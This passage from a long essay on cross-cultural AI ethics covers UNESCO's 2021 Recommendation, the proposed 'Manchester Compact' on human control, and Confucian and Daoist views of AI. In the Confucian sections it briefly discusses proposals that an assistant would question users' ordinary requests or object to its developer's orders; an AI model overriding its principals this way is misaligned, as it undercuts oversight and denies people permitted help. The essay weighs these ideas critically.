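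A defender of human rights can condemn the tracking but may not be able to stop it. The philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that none of the three main systems of AI regulation genuinely serves human rights. One condition he sets is the practical capacity to make and enforce rules for the main developers and users of AI.

### What became of the recommendations

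The 2020 paper ended with proposals for academics: joint research, translations of important documents, conferences that move between continents, and exchanges of doctoral students and young researchers. It set no targets, so nobody can say exactly how far the proposals succeeded.

Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh chaired the third workshop in 2022. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*, the speakers included a Brazilian diplomat, the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics and a UNESCO official who had worked on the agency's Recommendation on AI. This was a much wider group than in 2019. One of the panel questions was "how we can learn from each other". The organisers put the recordings online, so outsiders could hear what each speaker thought, but a conference talk rarely shows whether the speaker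 has recently changed their mind.

Translation has probably changed the most, for a reason the paper didn't predict. Language models can now turn a Chinese policy document into readable English in seconds, so a Western official no longer has to wait for one of the few specialists who read Chinese. A model can still write "the" where "a" would be better, and the official may not notice.

Cooperation between researchers has been harder to protect. Gabbott reported in 2023 that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, but that the number had fallen as relations worsened. In a 2021 survey, more than 42% of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States said they felt racially profiled by the American government, and exchange programmes can do little for researchers who are afraid to take part.

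By 2026 the two governments were further apart, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. According to People's Daily's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), a journalist asked China's foreign ministry in August about a reported American plan to tell members of a US-backed AI partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". The spokesman replied that China opposed making countries take sides. If the report was accurate, China had understood the plan correctly and objected to it.

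### A narrow agreement on human control

The last step of the argument, that countries can agree on practical rules despite different values, now faces a test. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

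- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

People can agree on the principle of human control for different reasons. A Christian might hold that only people answer to God for what they do, and a Confucian that only people can bear the duties of a parent or an official. Burnham's reason is that "elected governments serving the public" should shape the future of AI. The Chinese Communist Party could hardly endorse that statement, but it has an obvious reason of its own to oppose machines that nobody can control. The Compact will have a better chance if Burnham leaves his reason out of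 it.

No other government appears to have replied formally in the first few days, but the two most important had already made their views fairly clear. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that in September a Chinese spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He added that China regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. China may therefore accept the principle but dislike a compact that Britain negotiates through the G20.

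The American objection is more fundamental. President Trump seems to object less to safeguards than to giving other countries a say in them. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Later that month Trump said he would leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted even with Xi Jinping's. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety while announcing a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

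On this question, the Chinese government sounds closer to the British government than the American government does, which counts against the view that AI policy follows the boundaries between civilisations. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis, also mentions disagreements within the British government.

Even if everyone signed, they might agree only on the wording. Suppose a company lets an AI system design its own successor overnight, and an engineer approves the result in the morning without fully understanding it. One government could consider the approval human control while another considers it a formality. The second and third guardrails are more precise, since others can check whether a developer reported an incident or admitted an inspector. Unlike the first, they would also require governments to let outsiders examine their most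 valuable companies.

The principle of human control also does not solve Wong's problem. A government that used AI to track a minority could sign the principle in good faith, because its officials would control the AI throughout.

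## UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI: shared words and local meanings

Almost every government has accepted human control of AI in principle. On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, under which an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". According to UNESCO, all 193 adopted it by acclamation, without a vote. The Recommendation contains four values, eleven policy areas and ten principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight (UNESCO, 2022). States apply it voluntarily, and UNESCO can't punish a state that ignores it.

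### From 24 experts to 193 states

In March 2020 UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all the agency's regions. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, counts six Africans among them. They met online during the first months of the pandemic and had a version of the Recommendation ready by May. UNESCO consulted the public over the summer. The introduction to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports over 800 online responses, about 1,000 participants in meetings and workshops, and more than 50,000 comments. The experts finished revising by early September, so they are unlikely to have considered each comment carefully.

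In 1947 the UN's drafters declined to use the findings of UNESCO's inquiry into human rights, but this time the experts' draft went straight to governments. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that 48 member states sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the text. Delegates from 102 states, only about half of those that later adopted the Recommendation, then held formal negotiations online in April and June 2021. Between those sessions, experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so its delegates attended as observers.

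The arguments did not divide East from West. Britain and Singapore both preferred the Universal Declaration's wording on privacy. Despite a strong consensus for ruling out legal personality for AI, Japan asked the others to leave the debate open. Russia and Iran tried to delete a phrase giving human rights precedence, and Russia also tried to delete a reference in the same paragraph to local customs and religious traditions. The other delegates kept both, so a state may consider its customs, but human rights come first. The delegates were thus clearer than the Cambridge and Beijing scholars on Wong's question of whether rights are one value among others or a limit on all of them.

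The rapporteur, Immolatrix Geingos of Namibia, explained that the delegates made progress because many of them withdrew amendments that had no support. Delegates who withdraw an amendment for that reason are making a concession, and may still think the amendment was good. One exchange came closer to learning. The British delegation asked for the source of a paragraph about human interconnectedness, and the answer was ubuntu. Geingos's report quotes three African philosophers on what the idea means, but it doesn't record what the British delegation thought of the answer.

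### How "harmony" left the text

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, chaired the bureau that oversaw the experts' final draft. In an interview for the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, she said the experts took the paragraph's idea of interconnectedness from Africa and its idea of living in harmony with nature from Latin America and Asia. Yilma reports that she has elsewhere named Buddhism, Taoism and ubuntu as sources.

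The evidence of influence is strongest for ubuntu. The official report names it, and the experts' first wording is very close to a well-known passage by Archbishop Desmond Tutu. He wrote in 1999 that someone with ubuntu knows they belong "in a greater whole" and are diminished when others are "humiliated or diminished". The evidence for Asian and Latin American influence is mainly one drafter's recollection, though she was in a good position to know.

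The negotiations changed the experts' idea. A comparison of the final text with the September draft and the May draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), shows the changes.

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | Final text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
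| The "greater whole" to which everyone belongs | "is diminished when others are diminished in any way" | the same | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
| What solidarity tends towards | not mentioned | "consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment" | "care for others and the natural environment" |
| What AI should not undermine | people's safety | people's safety | people's safety, their freedom and their "autonomous decision-making" |

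The text in the last column already appeared in UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which the states' experts approved on 25 June. So the changes date from the months when governments were commenting and negotiating.

The new sentence about the greater whole matters most. In the interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem described people in West Africa who label pictures of city traffic for self-driving car companies, in terrible conditions and for almost no money. Under the 2020 wording, their mistreatment already damages a whole that includes the car's buyer. The final wording requires much less, since a free-market economist who had never heard of ubuntu could agree that a society thrives when its members can thrive.

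The change has some merit. Governments have often accused their critics of disturbing social harmony, and a value that tends towards consensus gives dissidents little protection. Some delegates may have had this in mind, though the rapporteur did not record their reasons. If so, they made the value better by liberal standards but less distinctively African.

Governments made other cuts. The experts' September 2020 draft called for the protection of privacy "both at the personal and collective level". The final text omits that phrase, along with a sentence about monitoring any "homogenizing tendency" in AI. But it also protects groups in ways that the corresponding paragraphs of the September draft did not. It forbids harm to any "human community" as well as to any human being, and it calls for respect for Indigenous peoples' control of their own data.

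Yilma complains that the Recommendation asserts human interconnectedness without explaining how it applies to AI. A developer who reads the passage cannot tell what to build differently. It is hard to name a requirement that would disappear if the passage were deleted, and the same is true of "conscience" in the Universal Declaration.

### Counting principles

Some researchers looked for worldwide agreement by counting the principles that existing guidelines shared. In the best-known count, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded the ethical principles in 84 documents. Gabriel relied on this analysis. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Solidarity, the principle closest to what the UNESCO experts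 took from ubuntu, appeared in six.

In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023) did the same for 200 documents, sorting their contents into 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common, appearing in more than four-fifths of the documents. Both counts describe a period, now over, when companies, ministries and professional bodies published principles rapidly and few governments had passed laws on AI. According to Yilma, the recent comprehensive surveys found no guidelines from African organisations.

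Such a count measures how many documents contain a word or one of its near-synonyms. It doesn't measure how many people hold the value, because a company's brochure and a government's national strategy each count once. It also doesn't measure how much anyone would give up for the value. The result depends partly on how coders group the principles. Corrêa and colleagues treated transparency, explainability and auditability as one principle, so a promise to publish source code and a promise to explain a refused loan to the applicant would both have counted towards it. Documents that copy lists of principles from other documents also inflate the count.

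Younas reads the overlap more favourably. He accepts that fairness may mean equity to a Western defender of rights, social harmony to a Confucian and divine justice to a Muslim jurist, but he thinks what matters is that they all recognise it as a question to address together. This is a reasonable inference from the counts, and a shared agenda at least lets people begin a discussion, but the agreement is only about which questions to ask. Jobin and her colleagues themselves found that the documents diverged over what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to carry them out.

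### Thin agreement and what it forbids

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt based an objection on that divergence in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many of the guidelines were modelled on medical ethics, where a short list of principles works fairly well. Mittelstadt argued that it works there because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that hold them to account. AI developers have much less of all this. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" also have conflicting, unresolved meanings, so agreement on the words can hide a political disagreement until somebody has to build a system.

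Under the Recommendation, AI systems that help to care for the ill should never undermine their dignity. In the case of the hospital assistant, the woman's children and the liberal bioethicist can both cite this sentence, because the children think despair would rob her of her dignity and the bioethicist thinks being lied to would.

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a partial defence of such sentences in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He recalls television pictures of people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about Czech life, but he understood the signs at once. The marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, and almost anyone could share those demands. Walzer calls this thin morality. If the marchers had gone on to discuss how a just society pays for its hospitals,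 they would have drawn on a thick morality, shaped by their own history and ideas, and outsiders might well have disagreed.

Walzer argues that people start with a thick morality, full of local detail, and do not build it up from a thin one. He thinks the thin part becomes visible when they face something that many others also find intolerable. If he is right, thin agreement should be most reliable about what to forbid.

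The Recommendation has one such sentence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It was not in the experts' draft of September 2020 and was added during the governments' review. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), an assessment by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, welcomed the addition. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were all members of UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation. A minister who wants to give every citizen a single score can no longer use one of the two excuses Wong described, that his culture has no objection to the practice, because his government has objected in writing.

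Still, the Recommendation does not define "social scoring" or "mass surveillance", and few governments describe their own programmes that way. A government that puts facial recognition cameras on every street corner will probably call it crime prevention. Global Partners Digital made a similar complaint about other undefined terms, such as "just" societies, which states can interpret to suit themselves. The European Union's AI Act had to be much more detailed to make its ban on social scoring enforceable. It forbids scores based on people's behaviour or character when these lead to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting in which the data arose, but courts still have to decide what is disproportionate.

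So the sentence rules out the clearest cases and leaves the rest open. It may be most useful to citizens. Ruttkamp-Bloem says Johannesburg is now full of surveillance cameras, and she hopes the Recommendation will encourage residents to ask what happens to the footage. Residents can now cite a text that their own government accepted.

### Fourteen experts define five words

People in different countries may understand the shared words differently. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. Of the 62 suitable candidates they found, 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Three of the 14 were from Bangladesh, two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each from Ghana, Kenya, Zambia, Jamaica, Mexico, France and the United States. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the interviewers asked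 each person to define five common AI ethics terms (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context".

Interviewees described privacy as something that families and communities negotiate with everyone's welfare and reputation in mind, and rejected the idea that it belongs only to individuals. People decide whether to share information based more on whom they know and trust than on what a consent form says. One interviewee objected that privacy laws "only recognize the individual", and explained that Māori speak of "us, rather than I".

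Transparency meant being able to question a system and hold someone responsible for it, which a technical description would not make possible. One interviewee described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain and became uneasy about sharing their data when nobody could tell them. The Jamaican interviewee distrusted AI because people can't see it or touch it.

To the interviewees, fairness meant access and representation. Engineers often test whether a system gives different groups equally good results, but a system can pass that test and still be useless to a village without electricity. One interviewee said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". Several also wanted local people to help design the systems.

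The other two terms, bias and explainability, also changed in meaning. Many interviewees saw bias as the imposition of foreign standards as well as a gap in the data. The Ghanaian interviewee cited online platforms that apply their own nudity rules in a country with different laws and attitudes. Explainability meant giving explanations in terms people already use. One of the New Zealanders pointed out that AI systems give answers with great confidence, and that the only way to check an answer is to know it already. Interviewees also added values they found missing from the usual lists, including respect, community and collective well-being.

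Oguine and colleagues call the difference between a principle's intended and local meanings a "translation gap". Their interviewees didn't reject the principles, so the gap is some evidence that people agreed only on the words. But the gaps differ. On transparency and fairness, the interviewees mostly wanted more than the frameworks require, and a developer with enough money could satisfy everybody. It could publish technical documentation and also train someone to talk to the farmers, and it could check its system for unequal results and also pay for an internet connection.

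Privacy is harder because no developer can build an assistant that follows both views of who has a claim to a diagnosis. If it belongs partly to the family, the dying woman's daughter may hear it, perhaps before her mother does, but if it belongs to the patient alone, the assistant must not tell the daughter without the patient's consent. Collective privacy can protect a family from a company, but it can also let relatives learn what a woman wants to keep from them. Had governments kept the "collective level" in the Recommendation, the text would have reflected the interviewees' view, but it would not have settled such a case.

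Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small. They recruited partly by convenience, don't claim that their findings generalise, and recommend interviewing non-experts. Nobody in the sample came from China, India or the Arab world. The evidence on privacy is thinner than it looks, because both quotations about it come from the same interviewee. The paper lists that person as a Bangladeshi academic, but the remark about Māori suggests a New Zealander, so the label may be wrong.

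The way the interviewers put the question probably affected the answers too. They presented five English terms from existing frameworks and asked participants for definitions based on their culture, which invites them to emphasise what is different about it. A researcher who started from a Bengali or Māori word might have got a different list. The study also had no comparison group, because it included an American and someone from France but did not compare their definitions with the others'. Plenty of people in Chicago would say that a service isn't fair if the poor can't use it, and they too complain about machines that sound confident. Some differences the study attributes to culture may instead be between people who write principles and people who live with the results.

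### What states have done with the Recommendation

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that several countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have adopted UNESCO's principles, and that Latin American and Caribbean governments aligned themselves with them in the joint Santiago Declaration. UNESCO also developed a method for assessing how ready a country is to govern AI. During the negotiations, Russia had objected that evaluation was outside UNESCO's remit, and the delegates answered that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States". Dozens of governments have since volunteered to take part.

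Countries have adopted the principles without adopting everything in the text. Yilma examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's has anything like the passage on interconnectedness, in a list of "key concepts" that includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity, and it doesn't mention ubuntu. The strategies of Mauritius and Egypt are weak evidence because they date from 2018 and 2019, before the Recommendation existed. But Egypt's 2023 charter for responsible AI is meant to interpret UNESCO's guidelines along with those of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and its five principles are standard in Western lists. Ghana's strategy proposes to review and circulate both sets of guidelines, but has no ethical framework of its own.

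The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) matches UNESCO's principles and policy areas with its own indicators. It has counterparts for fairness, human oversight and impact assessment, but none for development and international cooperation, the policy area in which governments promised to share AI's benefits. A government that wants to do well in such an index therefore has more reason to write an impact assessment than to help a poorer country.

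UNESCO has held four global forums on AI ethics since 2022. The latest, co-hosted by Saudi Arabia, opened in Riyadh on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, head of the Saudi data and AI authority, called for common principles, with policies that each country would tailor to its own priorities and "cultural contexts". This is close to what the Cambridge and Beijing scholars had proposed, and to the paragraph that Russia and Iran had tried to change. But that paragraph gives human rights precedence over custom, and Alghamdi mentions no such limit in Xinhua's short account. Without that limit, a government could adapt the Recommendation's sentence on mass surveillance to exempt its own practices.

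The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, partly because the Biden administration didn't want China to shape international norms for AI in America's absence. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, accusing UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes". The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. American companies can still follow the Recommendation, which offers guidance to private firms as well as states, but their government will have no vote on any revision after it leaves.

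## Chinese philosophy and AI: scholars' workshops and state forums

Chinese philosophers and officials use much the same vocabulary to discuss AI. Both speak of harmony, respect for different civilisations and mutual learning, sometimes at the same events. But a philosopher who recommends harmony may be making a claim about how people should handle disagreement, which others can test and reject, while an official may be arguing that foreigners should not interfere with the Chinese government. Anyone who wants AI norms to draw on Chinese thought needs to distinguish these two uses.

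### Workshops in Beijing and Hong Kong

The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank with a research centre at Peking University, held a workshop there at which sixteen scholars spoke. The institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes philosophers raising questions about the AI revolution and AI scientists giving technical replies, so the workshop was at least as much a dialogue between professions as between civilisations. The book *Intelligence and Wisdom*, edited by Song Bing, the director of the institute's China centre, followed in 2021. The table of contents in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* lists two Americans, Stephen Angle and Roger Ames, among specialists in Confucianism, Daoism and the *Book of Changes*. According to the institute's announcement, the Chinese edition also had chapters by AI researchers such as Zeng Yi, who worked on the 2020 paper with the Cambridge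 scholars. The English edition left these chapters out, so its readers got less of the scientists' side.

A 2023 conference in Hong Kong also produced a book. Its introduction, *The Significance of East-West Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist, Christian, Aristotelian and liberal contributions on subjects from large language models to sex robots. The editors think the chapters are best read as a conversation. Another Hong Kong conference, in October 2024, left much more time than usual for discussion. In *Global scholars gather in Hong Kong to discuss ethics of AI*, Checketts, one of the organisers, recalls that participants were hesitant at first, but that by the second day he often had to cut them short. Participants liked the idea of a unified Asian response to AI but worried that it would treat Asia as a single culture.

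Lively discussion is a good sign, but it doesn't show that anyone learned anything. The arguments are better evidence of what there is to learn.

### Can a machine have a role?

Confucians traditionally describe people through their relationships. The classics list five: ruler and official, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger brother, and friends. The relationships are hierarchical, but each person has duties to the other. A son must love and respect his father, who must love, raise and educate him. Someone who starts from this view can ask what role a machine has before deciding whether it is conscious or deserves rights.

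Craig Ihara, who used Confucian ideas to criticise Feinberg's case for rights, compared roles to positions in a basketball team. If the point guard doesn't pass to a team-mate who is free under the basket, she has let the team down, and any of them can complain without anyone needing a right to the ball. Some philosophers have extended the idea to robots. They argue that an engineer who wrecks a rescue robot for fun has failed in her duties to the rescue team, whether or not the robot has rights. On this view the robot has duties too, which depend on what the team is for.

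Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, explains that the philosopher Li Chenyang argues from "graded love", the Confucian doctrine that we owe most to our families and less to people further away. The doctrine allows for different degrees of moral attainment, and Li thinks this leaves more room for AI as a moral agent. JeeLoo Liu has drafted a Confucian code for robots, whose seventh rule would require a robot to help people who are trying to become morally better.

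That rule would change what an AI system does, which is hard to say of the passage on interconnectedness in UNESCO's Recommendation. Suppose the daughter of the woman in hospital asks the assistant to write a message saying that she can't visit this week. Most assistants would write it. An assistant trained on Liu's rule might first ask whether she could visit on Sunday instead. Anthropic's wish that Claude treat users as intelligent adults weighs against asking, and many daughters would find the question impertinent.

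Other Confucians would give the assistant a smaller role. Gan Chunsong, who also wrote for the Berggruen volume, holds that people learn in order to become persons, and that they learn through joy, frustration and a relationship with a teacher. He thinks AI can't have emotions, and that handing education over to it would destroy education's social purpose. Song writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that Confucians seem the most alarmed about AI of all Chinese philosophers, because robots that care for the old threaten the family relationships on which Confucianism rests. Di Toro notes that Confucians who write about AI tend to leave filial piety off their lists of values for machines, since it belongs to human families.

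On this view, the assistant could tell the daughter the visiting hours but should not replace the daughter as her mother's companion. A company that asked for "the Confucian rule" would find at least two rules, which would lead to different products.

### The noble person and the tool

"The noble person is not a tool" is a saying from the *Analects*. The noble person, or *junzi*, is someone of cultivated character, and the word for tool, *qi*, also means a vessel, which holds whatever people put in it. A noble person isn't confined to one use, and asks whether the use is right. Confucius once called his disciple Zigong a vessel, though when pressed he specified a precious one used in sacrifices, which suggests that being useful is not shameful even if it falls short of the ideal.

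Di Toro suggests that if AI is to become a moral model for people, its developers should keep the saying in mind when they train it. Nothing a noble person does is separate from morality. An assistant with such a character would object if the children told it to hide their mother's diagnosis to avoid a scene, and it would sometimes object to its developer too.

The same saying can support the opposite rule. People become noble through years of study and ritual, which involve the body and the emotions as well as the mind. If a machine can't go through this, it can't be noble, and perhaps it should remain a tool that people are careful not to imitate. This reading fits the principle of human control that the British government wants the G20 to accept, whereas an AI that judges its own orders fits it badly. Di Toro ends by asking whether a machine could ever develop as a *junzi* does. The saying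 doesn't settle this, so engineers given guidelines that quote it still wouldn't know which assistant to build.

Song places the demand on the engineers themselves. She finds that all three of China's main traditions hold that a good society begins with self-cultivation, and concludes that people won't create morally sound AI unless they reflect on their own conduct. If she is right, a rule would have to cover how a company recruits and rewards its staff, as well as how its model replies.

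### Are humans at the centre?

In the same essay, Song argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not give human beings "a supreme position within the universe". Classical Chinese thinkers placed people between heaven and earth, as a part of nature that has to learn from the rest. The Daoist Laozi wrote that people take their law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the *dao*, or way. Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal. Song thinks this outlook, together with a long acceptance of change, helps explain why Chinese philosophers have panicked less about AI than Western ones. Daoists already believe in immortals, so they can imagine a digital being as one more creature that surpasses humans in some respects.

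Song doesn't measure how much anyone panics. She also mentions that many Chinese philosophers didn't expect machines to become more intelligent than people, a view people can hold without drawing on Daoism.

Her claim about Confucianism faces a more serious objection from the texts. In *Early Confucian “Human Supremacy” and Its Daoist Critique*, Moeller (2023) finds that the *Mengzi* and the *Xunzi*, two founding works of the tradition, draw a strict line between humans and everything else and hold that people ought to dominate and domesticate other creatures. The Daoist *Zhuangzi* mocks this view in story after story. If Moeller is right, Chinese thinkers already disagreed about the place of humans more than two thousand years ago, and "Chinese non-anthropocentrism" is the position of one side.

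Daoists also disagree about what follows for AI. Li thinks a Daoist could accept that humans aren't so special, and that our future may lie in merging with advanced AI. Robin Wang, another contributor to the volume, argues that machines cannot "flow like Dao", because they can't grasp *ziran*, the spontaneity with which things act of their own accord. She still thinks designers could learn from Daoism how to make machines that adapt better to the unexpected.

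Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir. European guidelines of 2019 give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy", so the system could reasonably value the fish only for their use to people. On Song's view, the fish matter for their own sake. A Buddhist who puts compassion first would add that whatever can suffer has a claim on us, which could one day include machines. Neither view settles how many fish outweigh a harvest, but under both the system would have to consider the fish for their own sake.

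Di Toro sees a similar contrast between official texts. Chinese documents call for "people-centred" AI but don't mention human primacy. The omission is weak evidence, because an official who leaves primacy out of a document may never have thought about it.

### Who reads whom

Di Toro observes that Chinese scholars who write about AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, whereas European and North American authors show very little interest in Confucianism, Buddhism or other non-Western traditions. She gives no count, but *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* provides one for philosophy in general. In a sample of articles from elite English-language journals, 97% of citations were to work originally written in English, while articles in elite Chinese-language journals cited work in several languages. This pattern fits Di Toro's remark, although the figure measures language rather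 than tradition, so a citation of Angle's English books on Confucianism counts towards the 97%.

D'Ambrosio (2023), in *AI Ethics Beyond the Anglo-Analytic Approach*, sees a particular problem for AI in researchers' reliance on English-language analytic philosophy. He argues that they mostly choose it when they look to philosophy for help, and that it suits them because it breaks problems down much as they do. He contrasts two conversations about fathers. In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father, and Socrates asks him for a universal definition of piety. Confucius, asked about a father who has stolen a sheep, focuses on the relationship between father and son. D'Ambrosio imagines that Confucius would have scolded Euthyphro for being a bad son. He admits that he is generalising broadly and that analytic philosophers may accuse him of attacking a straw man.

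Chinese scholars also use Western ideas. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarises a talk at a forum in Hangzhou by Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who drew on the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze and the American writer Shoshana Zuboff to criticise data surveillance. He added an idea of his own, the "data scar", an unfavourable trace that a person can't remove from her record. His examples included a passenger who jumped from a ride-hailing car because she didn't trust the driver. Duan used foreign theories to understand a problem that already worried him, and he extended them, which looks very much like learning.

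Citing another tradition is weak evidence of having learned from it, since a footnote to Heidegger can be as ornamental as a mention of *ren* in a company's guidelines. Borrowed categories can also change what people find in their own tradition. JeeLoo Liu recommends Confucianism to robot designers as a form of virtue ethics, preferable to utilitarian and rule-based models. These are the standard categories in Western ethics courses, so some of what Western readers would learn from her could be ideas from their own tradition.

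But learning from another tradition requires reading its books, and the kind of learning MacIntyre described requires people who know both traditions well. Many Chinese philosophers have at least some of this knowledge, but few Western AI ethicists do apart from specialists on China. If Di Toro is right, Chinese philosophers have done most of the learning so far. This imbalance deprives Western AI ethicists of ideas they could use and Chinese philosophers of informed critics.

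Di Toro provides some of that criticism. Li proposes that AI systems used in care should have a *xin*, which scholars often translate as "heart-mind". Di Toro objects that in Chinese thought the *xin* is both physical and moral, and is the seat of emotions and desires as well as thought, so it's unclear how something without a body or feelings could have one. She is an Italian scholar using a Chinese concept to criticise a Chinese philosopher's proposal, and Li could accept her objection without adopting any Western premise. For the learning to be mutual, people who aren't specialists would also have to use ideas from other traditions. For example, a designer in California might rewrite a rule about elderly users after reading Gan.

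### The Chinese government's case

Xi Jinping announced the Global Civilization Initiative in March 2023. It calls on countries to respect the diversity of civilisations, to uphold the "common values of humanity", and not to impose their own values or models on others. Its best-known phrase is *wenming hujian*, "mutual learning among civilisations", which Chinese diplomats use freely. Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, applied it to the Silk Road history of Xi'an, the host city, in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*.

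On 17 July 2026 Xi made mutual learning one of four points about AI governance in a speech in Shanghai. Three journalists from Xinhua, the state news agency, explained it in a commentary three days later: 冯, 邢 and 唐 (2026), in *鼓励包容并蓄 促进文明互鉴* ("Encourage inclusiveness, promote mutual learning among civilisations"). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is more than a tool. Cultural preferences and choices of value enter it at every stage of development and use.
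2. AI could therefore erode the world's diversity of civilisations and the distinctiveness of national cultures, and it should not.
3. People everywhere nevertheless pursue peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. These common values should shape the values of AI.
4. Countries differ in history, culture and social system, and should respect these differences. AI should be a "symphony" of global cooperation, not one country's solo.

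The journalists add that AI can help civilisations understand one another, for example by translating films quickly. A basic principle of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, is "respect for the sovereignty of all countries and the diversity of civilisations". China is offering developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and plans to deploy its weather-warning system in thirty countries.

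The first step is sound, and the individualist lean that Jeripity Venkata measured in chatbots' advice supports it. The second resembles Gabriel's argument that nobody should impose one moral doctrine on the world through AI. The list in the third is universal and includes democracy and freedom, which may surprise people who think of the Chinese government as relativist. It is unclear who decides whether a country is living up to the list.

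### Sovereignty as a shield

China's answer on that point is mainly that each state decides for itself. The Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, requires anyone supplying AI to another country to respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. It opposes using superior AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs, "social system" or "social order". China submitted the initiative again to a United Nations commission in November 2025. A 2022 position paper, which Di Toro quotes, likewise calls on governments to develop AI ethics "suited to their national conditions".

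Critics can object that such clauses shield states from universal standards. Suppose a student asks a foreign company's chatbot about a protest that her government has banned people from discussing. The government can call an answer interference in its social order, and if the company obeys local law, the chatbot will refuse. Freedom is on the list of common values, but the government that banned the discussion also decides what freedom means. Pak-Hang Wong's worry that culture can serve as an excuse applies here too, because the state can invoke a whole civilisation. Officials speak for that civilisation at the forum, and the student, who also belongs to it, has no say there.

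Defenders of the Chinese position can reasonably reply that universal standards have also served powerful states. Song points out that the European Commission made clear in its 2020 white paper on AI that it was determined to export European values. The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in 2022, called for technology to reinforce "our highest values". Herskovits made a similar complaint about colonial powers in 1947. A small country whose schools depend on a foreign company's chatbot has good reason to want a sovereignty clause, whether the company is American or Chinese.

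The history is accurate, and it shows that powerful states shouldn't write the standards alone or exempt themselves, but it doesn't justify exempting any government. European hypocrisy, where it exists, doesn't help the student. The clause also protects states rather than cultures. A government could use it against a company in California, but a minority whose language is disappearing couldn't use it against that government. And China has accepted UNESCO's Recommendation, a universal standard that other countries helped to write and that gives human rights precedence over local custom. A critic can appeal to that text without relying on European or American standards.

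### Nishan, Macao and the difference it makes

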